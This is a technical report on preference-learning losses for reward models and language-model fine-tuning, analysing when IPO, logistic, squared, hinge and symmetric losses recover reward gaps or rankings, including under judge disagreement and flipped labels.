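Identity preference optimization (IPO) makes deliberate use of average win rates. Azar, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) as an alternative to DPO. They begin with a goal for the language model: its answers should beat opponents from a fixed distribution as often as possible, with a penalty of tau times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. The standard solution to such a problem is

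pi(a) proportional to pi_ref(a) exp(w(a)/tau).

IPO reaches this solution with a squared loss that, for each recorded preference, trains the log ratio log(pi/pi_ref) of the chosen answer to exceed that of the rejected answer by 1/(2 tau). Apart from a constant factor, this is the loss (1 - z)^2 with 2 tau log(pi/pi_ref) in place of the reward. By the average win rate result above, 2 tau log(pi/pi_ref) must equal 2 w(a) plus a constant. The log ratio therefore equals w(a)/tau plus a constant, which agrees with the theorem behind IPO.

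Azar and colleagues also consider applying a function to each preference probability before averaging over opponents. IPO uses the identity function, which leaves the probability unchanged. If the function is instead the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average for answer a is r(a) minus the mean reward of its opponents. This preserves the reward gaps between answers, and the goal becomes that of ordinary RLHF. Averaging the unchanged probabilities, as IPO does, compresses large gaps.

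IPO's compression helps when judges always choose the same option in a pair. In that case, DPO's logistic loss pushes the gap between log ratios toward infinity, but IPO stops at 1/(2 tau). A developer who needs exact gaps should still avoid taking them from an IPO-trained model.

### Matching the link to the judges

The test of adding up extends to other models of how judges choose. Suppose the preference probability is F(x) when the reward gap is x, for some continuous, increasing curve F. Under Bradley-Terry, F is the sigmoid function. If the loss has inverse link q, the best score h(x) for a pair with gap x satisfies q(h(x)) = F(x). The difference restriction then demands

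h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y)

for all gaps x and y. The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero, h(x) = cx. Hence q(cx) = F(x), which means that the inverse link must be the judges' own curve, stretched or squeezed horizontally by a constant factor. That factor only changes the unit of reward, and the developer can calculate it if F is known.

*Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2016) proves this result for the sigmoid curve. Each item is labelled positive or negative, and the aim is to score positive items above negative ones. Each training pair contains one positive and one negative item. In this setting the Bradley-Terry formula follows from probability theory rather than from an assumption about judges, and the log odds of being positive serve as the reward. For example, if one item has a 90% chance of being positive and another has a 75% chance,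 their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. Given that exactly one of them is positive, the odds that it is the first are 9/3, or 3 to 1.

Menon and Williamson consider strictly proper composite losses with a differentiable link. They show that the best pair scores are differences between the scores of the two answers, for every distribution of the data, exactly when the inverse link is 1/(1 + exp(-cv)), where c is a nonzero constant. The other results in this report need a positive c, so that higher scores mean better answers. The logistic loss has c = 1 and the exponential loss has c = 2. The squared loss has a linear link, so it isn't in this family.

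They also prove that the difference restriction leaves the lowest risk unchanged if and only if at least one unrestricted minimiser is a difference. This supplies the premise missing from the two-step argument.

The condition concerns only the link, which converts between probabilities and scores. A developer can combine any strictly proper loss on probabilities with a sigmoid link and still recover the gaps. The Savage loss, for example, recovers them by combining the squared loss on probabilities with a sigmoid link. Squaring the error therefore doesn't prevent recovery, but the wrong link does. However, the squared loss is no longer convex when combined with a sigmoid link.

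A second repair drops the requirement that a pair's score be the difference between two rewards. A model that reads both answers and computes one score for the pair can reach 0.762, 0.462 and 0.905 with the squared loss. Converting these scores to probabilities and then to log odds gives the true gaps. But such a model needs data about every kind of pair, and it doesn't provide the reward for each single answer that RLHF needs. The developer would have to fit rewards to the estimated gaps afterwards, and with real data the gap between answers A and C wouldn't exactly equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

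The squared loss would also recover the reward gaps, up to a constant factor, if judges' preference probabilities rose in a straight line with the gap. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises DPO beyond the Bradley-Terry model and pairs the squared loss with the line F(x) = (1 + tau x)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. For gaps within the cut-offs, the best score, 2 eta - 1, equals tau x, so the scores add up across pairs as the gaps do. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0, for example, have gaps of 2, 1 and 3. With tau = 1/3, the preference probabilities are 0.833, 0.667 and 1, and the squared loss gives scores of 0.667, 0.333 and 1, which are exactly one third of the gaps. With tau = 1/2, the gap of 3 lies beyond the cut-off at 2, and the best scores become 1, 0.5 and 1. The recovery fails because the first two scores no longer sum to the third.

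If judges' choice probabilities followed a straight line, they would never make a mistake once the reward gap reached 1/tau. If they preferred A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the line would give A a 110% chance of being preferred to C, which the cut-off would reduce to 100%. The Bradley-Terry model gives 94%. A straight line may be a fair approximation for answers of similar quality, but it's a poor general model of judges who sometimes err.

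The logistic loss also depends on its model of the judges being correct. Suppose the judges follow the Thurstone model, which has normally distributed errors, and three items have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The preference probabilities are then 0.977 for the first item over the second, 0.841 for the second over the third, and 0.999 for the first over the third. The corresponding log odds are 3.76, 1.67 and 6.61. The first two add up to 5.43 rather than 6.61, so no set of rewards can match all three. With equal numbers of comparisons, minimizing the logistic loss gives gaps of 3.88 and 1.69, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 2. The loss -ln Phi(z), where Phi is the cumulative normal distribution, would recover the gaps from these judges but would distort them if the judges followed Bradley-Terry.

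### Does every loss suit every judge?

The need for a match seems to conflict with the main theorem of Zhou and colleagues. They prove that for any strictly increasing function that defines a training loss and any strictly increasing preference curve, some strictly proper loss connects the two. They conclude that any such loss can work with any model of human choice in their framework, so developers needn't justify a loss by appealing to Bradley-Terry.

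The theorem's conclusion holds only in a weaker sense than recovery. A proper loss on probabilities has two parts, one penalty for when the judge picks A and another for when the judge picks B. The proof matches one part to the training loss and constructs the other so that the combination is proper. But preference training uses the same formula for both outcomes, with the two answers exchanged, so its second penalty may differ from the constructed one.

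The exponential loss with Bradley-Terry judges shows the difference. Let o be the odds of A beating B that we get by applying sigma to the model's score. The training loss is o when the judge picks B and 1/o when the judge picks A. Its expected value, eta/o + (1 - eta) o, is lowest at the square root of the true odds, so applying sigma to the scores gives the wrong probabilities. The construction in the proof keeps the penalty o when the judge picks B, but its penalty when the judge picks A is -ln o, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the expected loss is then -eta ln o + (1 - eta) o, which is lowest at the true odds, as a proper loss requires.

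This particular error is easy to undo, because taking the square root of the odds halves every gap. Other combinations, such as the squared loss with Bradley-Terry judges, distort the gaps in ways that no constant factor can correct. (IPO's squared loss falls outside the theorem in any case. It rises again when the score passes its target, and the theorem covers only losses that keep moving in one direction.)

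Zhou and colleagues also describe a special case, the canonical connection, in which the preference curve comes from the proper loss. If the loss's two penalties mirror each other, the training formula matches both and the model returns the preference probability. DPO is an example of this case.

Even if nobody knows the judges' curve, the preference probabilities contain more than a ranking. Zhou and colleagues build on a classical theory of measurement to show when some reward function and some increasing curve F can explain a set of choices. The central condition is that strengths of preference combine consistently. Suppose judges prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to G. Then they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to G. When such conditions hold, a higher preference probability always means a larger reward gap.

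In the running example, the probabilities 0.881 and 0.731 show that A is further above B than B is above C, whatever the curve. If C has reward 0 and A has reward 1, B's reward must be below one half. Comparisons with more answers would narrow this range. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength of preference determines the reward function except for its zero point and unit. A loss that recovers preference probabilities can supply such a ranking even when its user doesn't trust the Bradley-Terry formula.

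### Which comparisons and models allow recovery?

Even with a correctly matched loss, exact recovery requires comparisons that connect all the answers, directly or through other answers. Nishimori and colleagues assume that every pair has a positive chance of appearing in the data, which is a stronger condition than necessary. The true rewards give every pair in the data its lowest possible loss, so any other minimiser must give the same gaps for those pairs. If the data connect A to B and B to C, the gap between A and C follows by addition. A hundred answers can be connected with as few as 99 pairs.

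Indirect comparisons can be more informative than direct ones, because large gaps are hard to measure. If two answers differ in reward by 6, estimating the gap from 2n direct judgements gives a variance of about 203/n. If a third answer lies halfway between them, n judgements comparing it with each answer give two estimated gaps, each with a variance of about 22/n. Their sum estimates the full gap with a variance of about 44/n, less than a quarter of the direct estimate's variance for the same number of judgements.

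With finite data, a connected chain of comparisons is not enough. If the answers can be split into two groups so that no answer in the lower group ever beats one in the upper group, raising all the upper rewards together keeps reducing the logistic loss, so the estimate is never finite. This always happens with a single judge's ranking if the model gives every answer its own free reward.

Reward models avoid this only because they share parameters between answers. A network trained on similar answers that win in one prompt and lose in another can't raise one answer's reward without affecting the others. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise argue that standard RLHF can learn the strength of preferences only by generalising from one comparison to another. The size of a reward gap therefore depends partly on which answers the network represents as similar.

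When answers share parameters, the reward model must also be able to represent the true reward. Suppose the true gaps are 2 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 3 between A and C, but the model can use only one feature, which has the values 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The model must then give the first two pairs the same gap. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the logistic loss leads to gaps of 1.45, 1.45 and 2.91. If the developer collects only comparisons of A with B, the gap between A and B is correct at 2, but the gap between B and C is twice its true size. With a model this limited, the choice of pairs affects the learned reward even when the loss matches how the judges choose.

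### What if the judges want different things?

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between judges as random error around one shared reward. When judges have different rewards, the data contain only the average of their preference probabilities, and the logistic loss converts this average into a difference in reward that may not match any judge's.

Suppose 70% of judges rate answer A above answer B by a reward gap of 1, while the other 30% rate B above A by 6. Each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. The majority choose A with probability 0.731 and the minority with probability 0.002, so A wins 51.2% of the comparisons overall. Fitting the logistic loss to the pooled comparisons gives a gap of 0.05 in favour of A, but the average of the judges' gaps is 0.7 x 1 - 0.3 x 6 = -1.1, in favour of B.

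The strong feelings of the minority count for little because a probability can't fall below zero. A minority gap of 60 would lead to almost the same learned reward. No proper loss can avoid this, since a population that agreed on a gap of 0.05 would produce the same records for this pair. (The average gap assumes that a unit of reward means the same for both groups. If the minority were simply more consistent judges, their larger gaps might not reflect stronger feelings.)

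With more than two answers, the average of several Bradley-Terry curves generally doesn't follow Bradley-Terry itself, and the difference restriction forces another compromise. If pairs again consist of independent draws, setting the slope of the logistic risk to zero gives

E[sigma(r(a) - r(b))] = w(a),

where the average runs over the opponents b. The logistic loss therefore chooses rewards whose predicted average win rates match the real ones. The left side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher average win rate always receives a higher reward, whatever mixture of people produced the data.

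Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell reach this conclusion in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which studies hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgement but doesn't appear in the data. They identify the resulting order with the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats across the voters' rankings.

The Borda order can place an answer above one that most judges prefer. Suppose 55% of judges always rank A above B and B above C, while 45% always rank B above C and C above A. If the three answers appear equally often, their average win rates are 0.533 for A, 0.650 for B and 0.317 for C. Fitting the logistic loss places B above A by 0.53, which implies that 63% of judges prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Without C in the data, fitting the same loss would correctly recover the 55% majority for A.

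Whether it is a mistake for B to win depends on the purpose. No judge ranks B last, while 45% rank A last, so a developer who wants one answer for everyone might well choose B. But B's reward doesn't exactly measure any judge's preferences, and it changes with the other answers being compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, because a wide distribution can indicate disagreement that is lost in a single number.

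## Why do symmetric losses lose the reward scale, and do they keep the ranking?

A symmetric loss satisfies phi(z) + phi(-z) = K for every z, where K is a constant. The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses have this property, which makes them resistant to wrong labels. It also makes them fail the derivative test, so you can't recover the preference probability from their scores.

The expected loss shows where the preference probability goes. For a pair with preference probability eta and score v, replacing phi(-v) with K - phi(v) turns the expected loss into

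eta phi(v) + (1 - eta)(K - phi(v)) = (1 - eta) K + (2 eta - 1) phi(v).

The score affects only phi(v), and eta affects only the constant and the factor in front of phi(v). If eta is above one half, the factor is positive and the best score is wherever phi is lowest. If eta is below one half, the best score is wherever phi is highest, which by symmetry is the negative of that score. The best score is therefore the same whether 51% or 99% of judges prefer the first answer.

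Charoenphakdee and colleagues state this as a theorem. If a classification-calibrated symmetric loss has its minimum at M, the minimiser for a pair is M sign(eta - 1/2). If the loss keeps falling without ever reaching a minimum, M goes to infinity. (When eta is exactly one half, the expected loss is K/2 at every score. The loss then gives a model no reason to score two equally good answers equally.)

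### What sets the size of the learned rewards?

The ramp loss is zero whenever z is 1 or more, so M can be any number from 1 upwards. In the running example, where the true rewards of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, the ramp risk is lowest whenever A is at least 1 above B and B is at least 1 above C. Rewards of (2, 1, 0), (101, 1, 0) and (101, 100, 0) all meet this condition. Each set has expected losses of 0.119 on A and B, 0.269 on B and C, and 0.047 on A and C, which are the lowest possible. In the last set, the gap between B and C is a hundred times the gap between A and B, although in the true rewards it is only half as large.

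The sigmoid loss, phi(z) = 1/(1 + exp(z)), never reaches its lower limit of zero. For A against B, the expected loss exceeds its own lower limit by 0.091 at the true gap of 2, by 0.0051 at a gap of 5 and by 0.00003 at a gap of 10, so longer training keeps widening all the gaps. This happens for any pair in which judges favour one item, whereas with the logistic loss it happens only when judges are unanimous.

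In practice, other constraints keep the learned gaps finite. Some developers clip the rewards to a fixed range, and some add a penalty for large scores. If the penalty is 0.01 times half the squared score, training with the sigmoid loss puts A 3.1 above B. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the gap is 5.0. Neither result is an estimate of the true gap, which is 2.

Without clipping or a penalty, the size of the learned score depends on when training ends. Suppose each pair has its own score v, which starts at zero and follows the negative gradient of the expected sigmoid loss. Integrating over time gives v + sinh(v) = (2 eta - 1) t/2 at time t, where sinh(v) = (exp(v) - exp(-v))/2.

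| Training time | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 6.62 | 6.11 | 6.79 |
| True gap | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The stronger preference has the higher score at both times because eta still controls how fast a score grows, so a partly trained model contains some evidence about the strength of preferences. Turning that evidence into probabilities would require knowing t, but a neural network has no single t, because its pairs share parameters and some are learned faster than others. The evidence also fades with training, as the ratio of the score for A against B to the score for B against C falls from 1.47 at time 10 to 1.08 at time 1,000.

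The unhinged loss, phi(z) = 1 - z, is a straight line, and it is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from changes of slope and height. Symmetry means that phi(z) = K - phi(-z). If phi is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so phi must be both, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. A sloping line goes below zero somewhere, so a symmetric loss that never goes negative can't be convex, which makes it harder to minimise. The ramp loss, for example, is flat below -1 as well as above 1, so a model that starts out scoring a pair at -3 when the first answer is better gets no gradient from that pair.

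### Does the right sign for each pair give the right order?

A reward model might still rank the answers correctly without the scale. Classification calibration means only that the unrestricted minimiser has the right sign for every pair. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that a symmetric loss has this property exactly when its lowest value over positive z is below its lowest value over zero and negative z. Any symmetric loss that never rises and has a negative slope at zero meets this condition, including the sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses.

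Symmetric losses such as the sigmoid and ramp also limit how many errors an imperfectly trained model can make. For both, the lowest loss is 0 when z is positive and 1/2 otherwise. Because these values differ by 1/2, the model's error rate in predicting judges' choices exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most twice the excess risk. If the excess risk is 0.01, for example, the error rate is at most 0.02 above its minimum. The same bound allows more misordered pairs when judges are closely divided. If judges split 55 to 45 on a pair, predicting the less popular answer raises the error rate on that pair by only 0.10, so if every pair were like this, the model could still misorder a fifth of them.

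Nishimori and colleagues claim that minimising the risk with any classification-calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward, one that puts a above b whenever the true reward does. Their proof assumes that judges prefer a to b more than half the time exactly when a has the higher true reward, and that every pair has a positive chance of appearing in the data.

The proof starts with a theorem of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), who showed that if a loss is classification-calibrated and a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible risk, the classifiers' error rates approach the lowest possible error rate. Misordering a pair adds |2 eta - 1| times the pair's frequency to the error rate, so if there are finitely many answers and every pair has a positive frequency, a model with the lowest error rate can't misorder any pair that has a favourite. By the first assumption, the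 favourite of each pair is the answer with the higher true reward.

The first step has a gap because it relies on two different definitions of "lowest possible risk". Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe let a classifier give every input any score, and here each input is a pair of answers, so their minimum is over all scoring functions on pairs. Nishimori and colleagues take the minimum over reward functions, whose scores must obey the difference restriction. The two agree only if a single reward function can reach, or at least approach, the best expected loss on every pair at once. Exact recovery with the squared loss failed because the same premise was missing. The theorem assumes that a best reward function exists, but that doesn't fill the gap, because this function may still have a higher risk than the best unrestricted scores.

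### Why the ramp and sigmoid losses pass

With the ramp and sigmoid losses, a single set of rewards can bring the expected loss on every pair to its minimum, or arbitrarily close to it. If the rewards put the answers in their true order, with a distance L between neighbours, every pair has a gap of at least L in the right direction. With the ramp loss, L = 1 is enough to give every pair its lowest expected loss. With the sigmoid loss, the expected loss on every pair approaches its lower limit as L grows. Requiring the gaps to be differences between rewards doesn't raise the lowest achievable loss, because widening a gap in the right direction never increases the expected loss, and all the gaps can be large at once.

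The argument assumes only that the majority's choices fit some ranking, so it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. The conclusion of Nishimori and colleagues' theorem is therefore correct for the ramp and sigmoid losses under the stated assumptions, and for any preference curve that rises through one half at a reward gap of zero.

When some pairs are missing from the data, symmetric losses can fail to recover the ranking even where the logistic loss still recovers the exact reward differences. Suppose the data compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C. The logistic loss still gives the gap between B and C by subtraction. The ramp loss only places A at least 1 above each of the others, which leaves the order of B and C open. With 100 answers, any 99 pairs that connect them all are enough for the logistic loss, but the ramp and sigmoid losses need all 99 pairs of neighbours in the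 true order, which nobody knows beforehand.

These losses keep the majority's order, which can differ from the order that the logistic loss learns. In the earlier population, where 55% of judges always rank A above B above C and 45% always rank B above C above A, the logistic loss puts B first. But a majority prefers A to B and A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. These choices fit the order A, B, C, so the ramp and sigmoid losses put A first. In voting theory terms, they choose the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, rather than the winner of the Borda count. Changing the loss to deal with careless labelling therefore also changes how the model resolves real disagreement between people.

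If the majority's preferences form a cycle, no order can agree with the majority on every pair, and the factor 2 eta - 1 matters again. Say 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, and the data contain the three pairs equally often. The factors are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The sigmoid loss favours the order A, B, C, which reverses only the weakest preference, C over A.

This holds in general for the sigmoid loss with finitely many answers. If we add an independent draw from the same Gumbel distribution with scale 1 to each reward, the probability that b ends up above a is exactly the sigmoid loss at the gap between a and b. The risk of any reward function is therefore, up to a constant, the average over these random orders of the total factor on reversed pairs, with each pair weighted by its frequency. This average can't be lower than the total for the best single order,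 and a reward function with that order gets arbitrarily close to that total as its gaps grow.

### Three losses that lose the order

In 2019, Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that classification calibration is not sufficient for AUC-consistency, even when the loss is symmetric. A loss is AUC-consistent if minimising it over differences between item scores always ranks items with a higher chance of being positive above those with a lower chance. The notion comes from Gao and Zhou, who showed in 2015 that a pairwise form of calibration is necessary for it.

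Their counterexample is an artificial loss that equals 0 at z = 1, 1 at z = -1 and 1/2 everywhere else. Three items have probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 of being positive. The pair of top and bottom items has a weight of 1, and the two neighbouring pairs have a weight of 0.5 each. The loss is below 1/2 only when the gap between two scores is exactly 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have the right order, but only the two neighbouring pairs have that gap, for a total weight of 1. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 put that gap between the top item and each of the others, for a total weight of 1.5. Minimising the loss therefore gives two items the same score even though their probabilities differ.

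Losses that people would actually use to train a reward model fail for a similar reason. For each pair, the hinge and squared losses are minimized at a finite reward gap, but the gaps between A and B and between B and C needn't sum to the gap between A and C. The numbers in the next three examples are original calculations, not results from either paper. They assume unlimited data and Bradley-Terry judges, so the majority always agrees with the true reward.

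Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and each pair appears equally often. Judges prefer A to B with probability 0.550, B to C with probability 0.525 and A to C with probability 0.574. For each pair alone, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the learned rewards differ by 1. All three gaps can't be 1, because if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C.

Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C minimise the expected loss, so B and C are tied. Lowering C would reduce the expected loss on B against C by 0.050 per unit of reward, but it would push the gap between A and C past 1, which adds 0.426 per unit. Raising B would give the same 0.050 reduction but add 0.100 per unit on A against B. The total expected loss is convex, and a check of the remaining directions rules out any other minimiser.

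In the original running example, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the hinge loss gets the order right and learns 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to C so consistently that a learned gap of 2 adds very little to the loss. If all three true rewards shrink by the same factor, the learned rewards for B and C become tied once the true gap between them falls below about 0.43, where 61% of judges prefer B. So the hinge loss tends to lose the order among answers of similar quality. Nishimori and colleagues cite SLiC-HF (Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a method that trains language models on preferences with a hinge loss.

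When the two answers in a pair aren't independent draws, the squared loss can rank two answers in the wrong order. For example, suppose the true rewards are 4.1 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C and 2 for D, and almost all the comparisons are of A with C, C with D, and D with B.

The squared loss is minimized by a reward gap of 2 eta - 1, which can't exceed 1. This puts A above C by 0.967. It also puts D above C and B above D by 0.762 each, so B is above C by 1.523. The learned reward of B is therefore 0.556 higher than that of A, although A is the better answer. This happens because A is linked to C by one comparison and B by two, through D, and the squared loss compresses one large gap more than it compresses two medium ones.

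B still ends up 0.298 above A when the three remaining pairs are also compared, each a tenth as often as each of the main three. Every pair then has a positive chance of appearing, so the example meets both assumptions of the theorem. The logistic loss recovers all the gaps from the same data, including A's true lead of 0.1 over B.

Data like this could arise if a company compared each new model's answers mainly with those of the model just before it. An answer that reached its position through many narrow wins would then have an advantage over one that beat a weak opponent once by a wide margin.

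**Unhinged loss.** The unhinged loss has no preferred finite gap. Its risk falls without limit as the gaps grow, so it has a minimiser only if something bounds the rewards. Suppose that all rewards must lie between -M and M. Apart from a constant, minimising the risk in the running example means maximising

0.762 (r(A) - r(B)) + 0.462 (r(B) - r(C)) + 0.905 (r(A) - r(C)),

where each coefficient is 2 eta - 1 for its pair. Collecting the terms for each answer gives

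1.667 r(A) - 0.300 r(B) - 1.367 r(C).

Each reward now appears separately, so each goes to one of its limits. The loss is smallest when A's reward is M and the rewards of B and C are both -M. B and C get equal rewards even though B beats C 73% of the time, because B's heavy losses against A outweigh its wins against C. With more answers, each reward still goes to a limit. If the two answers in each pair are drawn independently, an answer's reward is M when its average win rate is above one half and -M when it is below.

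Removing the bound doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Rewards of t for A, -t for B and -0.9t for C put C above B, but their risk falls without limit as t grows. Nishimori and colleagues extend their theorem to sequences of reward functions whose risk approaches the lowest possible value, but this sequence is a counterexample.

It also affects Charoenphakdee and colleagues' theorem that a symmetric loss is AUC-consistent if it never increases and has a negative slope at zero. The unhinged loss meets both conditions. Their proof shows that one can improve any misordered scoring function by moving the items above some point up and the rest down. (The published construction moves both items of the misordered pair down, but moving the better one up instead fixes it.) For the sigmoid and ramp losses, this argument reaches the right conclusion, at least with finitely many items, because a misordered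 pair always adds at least half its weight to the loss, however large the other gaps are. With the unhinged loss, however, larger gaps elsewhere can offset the loss from any misordered pair.

*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the preprint, repeats in its abstract the claim that symmetric losses give a reward that preserves the ranking. This is correct for the ramp and sigmoid losses, the two used in the preprint's language-model experiments, but the unhinged loss is an exception.

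### How much room the ramp and sigmoid losses need

Bounded rewards can also cause problems for the ramp and sigmoid losses, because both are nearly straight lines close to zero and behave like the unhinged loss when the rewards can't spread out. In the running example, the sigmoid loss ties B with C unless the highest and lowest permitted rewards are more than 1.47 apart, and the ramp loss ties them unless the gap is more than 1. A larger set of answers needs a larger gap.

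This may matter when the language model itself supplies the rewards. Nishimori and colleagues propose SymPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one. At the setting they used, the reward of an answer is 0.1 times log(pi/pi_ref). A spread of 1.47 in the reward requires a spread of 14.7 in the log ratio, so training must change the relative probability of two answers by a factor of about 2.4 million. An answer of 200 tokens (word fragments) reaches that factor if the log probability of each token shifts by 0.07. Long answers could thus reach the required spread, while short answers or a brief training run might leave the sigmoid loss in the range where it acts like the unhinged loss.

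### The unhinged loss on handwritten digits

We can check the two-level reward against an experiment by Nishimori and colleagues. They paired images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used the digit in each image as its true reward. They excluded pairs of the same digit and drew the preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so an image of a 2 beats an image of a 1 with probability 0.731. They trained a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. Its rewards could range from -20 to 20. The test score was the percentage of 1,000 new pairs in which the network gave the larger digit the higher reward.

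Without any added label errors, the logistic, hinge, ramp and sigmoid losses scored between 89.4% and 92.2%. The unhinged loss scored 77.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs. Its lower score therefore can't be the result of added label errors.

The calculation for bounded rewards predicts a number close to this. If all ten digits are equally common, the digits 5 to 9 win more than half of their comparisons and the digits 0 to 4 win less than half. (A 5 wins about 55% of the time against the other nine digits.) The unhinged loss should therefore give a reward of 20 to every image of a 5 or higher and -20 to every other image. Of the 45 pairs of different digits, 25 have one digit from each group, and these rewards order them correctly. The other 20 pairs are ties, and guessing gets half of them right, for a total of 35 out of 45, or 77.8%.

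The prediction uses nothing from the results, so a match within 0.1 points is striking. But it depends on how the test treats ties. Always picking the first image in a tie would also be right half the time, since the order of the images is random, but counting every tie as an error would give only 55.6%. Trained networks may also avoid exact ties by giving slightly different rewards to different images.

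A single average is weak evidence for a mechanism, and the unhinged loss has another known problem. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to separate even from odd MNIST digits. With clean labels, the unhinged loss gave 50.2% balanced accuracy, no better than guessing, while the other six losses gave between 97.8% and 99.1%. They also trained networks on pairs of one even and one odd digit to score the even digit higher. Networks trained with the unhinged loss ordered 85.0% of these pairs correctly, compared with at least 99.5% for the other losses. Two reward levels would be enough for a perfect score on this task, so the failure has a different cause. They suggest the cause may be that the loss has no lower limit, so a network can keep lowering its average loss by raising scores that are already right.

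The same difficulty could have lowered the score in the preference experiment, in which case the agreement with 77.8% would be partly luck. The clipping at 20 makes this less likely, because it supplies the missing limit, but doesn't rule it out. Accuracy for each pair of digits would distinguish the two explanations. A network that had learned two levels would order a 4 and a 5 almost perfectly, because they fall on opposite sides of the divide, but would do no better than chance on a 5 and a 9. A network that had trained badly should order a 5 and a 9 more accurately than a 4 and a 5, because the labels for a 5 and a 9 are far more consistent.

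## What do symmetric losses gain when preference labels are wrong?

People who judge answers sometimes click the wrong button, misread an answer or stop paying attention, so the record shows the reverse of what they prefer. The simplest model of these mistakes gives every record the same chance of being reversed, called the flip rate epsilon, regardless of the pair or which answer the judge preferred. These flips add to the variation in the Bradley-Terry model, where a judge sometimes sincerely prefers the answer with the lower reward.

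Suppose a record has the loss phi(z) when it is right. A flip changes this to phi(-z), so the expected loss is

(1 - epsilon) phi(z) + epsilon phi(-z) = (1 - 2 epsilon) phi(z) + epsilon (phi(z) + phi(-z)).

For a symmetric loss the last bracket is the constant K. Averaging over all records gives

noisy risk = (1 - 2 epsilon) x clean risk + epsilon K.

If epsilon is below one half, the factor in front of the clean risk is positive, so any reward function with a lower clean risk than another also has a lower noisy risk. This holds for every set of reward functions, and the developer doesn't need to know epsilon. If epsilon is exactly one half, all reward functions have the same noisy risk, and if it is above one half, their order reverses.

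In the running example, A's true reward is 2 higher than B's. With clean labels, the expected sigmoid loss on this pair is 0.210 if the model puts A above B by 2, and 0.790 if it puts B above A by 2. Flipping 20% of the labels changes these losses to 0.326 and 0.674. The difference shrinks to 60% of its former size, but the correct order still has the lower loss.

Nishimori and colleagues apply this result, which comes from work on classification, to reward functions. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) also proves a converse for classification. A loss must be symmetric if it ranks all scoring functions, including those that pick their scores at random, the same way at every flip rate.

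### What flips do to the logistic loss

For the logistic loss, phi(z) + phi(-z) grows with the size of z instead of staying constant. It is 1.39 at z = 0, 2.25 at z = 2 and 5.01 at z = 5, so flipped labels have the same effect as a penalty on large reward gaps.

The same effect is visible in the preference probabilities. If judges prefer the first answer with probability eta, the records show it winning with probability (1 - 2 epsilon) eta + epsilon, and the logistic loss fits the log odds of that recorded probability. At a flip rate of 0.2:

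| True gap | Preference probability | Recorded probability | Log odds of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.772 | 1.22 |

When 20% of the labels are flipped, the recorded probability can't exceed 0.8 and the log odds can't exceed 1.39, however large the true reward gap is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this limit in a small simulation in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They trained a reward model on a single pair in which the better answer always wins unless the label is flipped. With the logistic loss, the model's preference probability converged to 0.8 when they flipped 20% of the labels and to 0.6 when they flipped 40%.

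The compression cannot be detected from the records of a single pair, because a recorded probability of 0.728 could come from a reward gap of 2 with 20% of labels flipped or from a gap of 0.99 with none flipped.

The compressed log odds also no longer add up. The values for A over B and B over C are 0.99 and 0.57, which sum to 1.56, but the value for A over C is 1.22. No set of rewards can match all three, as with the squared loss on clean labels. When each pair is compared equally often, the logistic loss puts A above B by 0.88 and B above C by 0.47. Both gaps are less than half their true size, and their ratio is 1.9 instead of 2.

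### When do flips change the order?

The flips in the table don't change which option the majority prefers. At any flip rate below one half, the recorded probability is above one half whenever eta is. If every pair could have its own score, minimising any classification-calibrated loss would therefore still favour the right option, as van Rooyen and colleagues point out. Symmetric losses can improve the ranking only when something, such as a restricted model or a shortage of data, prevents each pair from reaching its own best score.

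The difference restriction alone can be enough to make the logistic loss misrank answers when labels are flipped. In the earlier example, the true rewards are 4.1 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C and 2 for D, and almost all comparisons are of A with C, C with D, and D with B. On clean labels the logistic loss recovers every gap. With 20% flips, it shrinks the gap of 4.1 between A and C to 1.33, and each gap of 2 to 0.99. B is two of these smaller gaps above C, so it ends up 0.65 above A, although A is better. If the other three pairs also appear, each a tenth as often, B is still about 0.3 above A with unlimited data. The sigmoid and ramp losses then put A first, because a slight majority of the comparisons between A and B still favours A.

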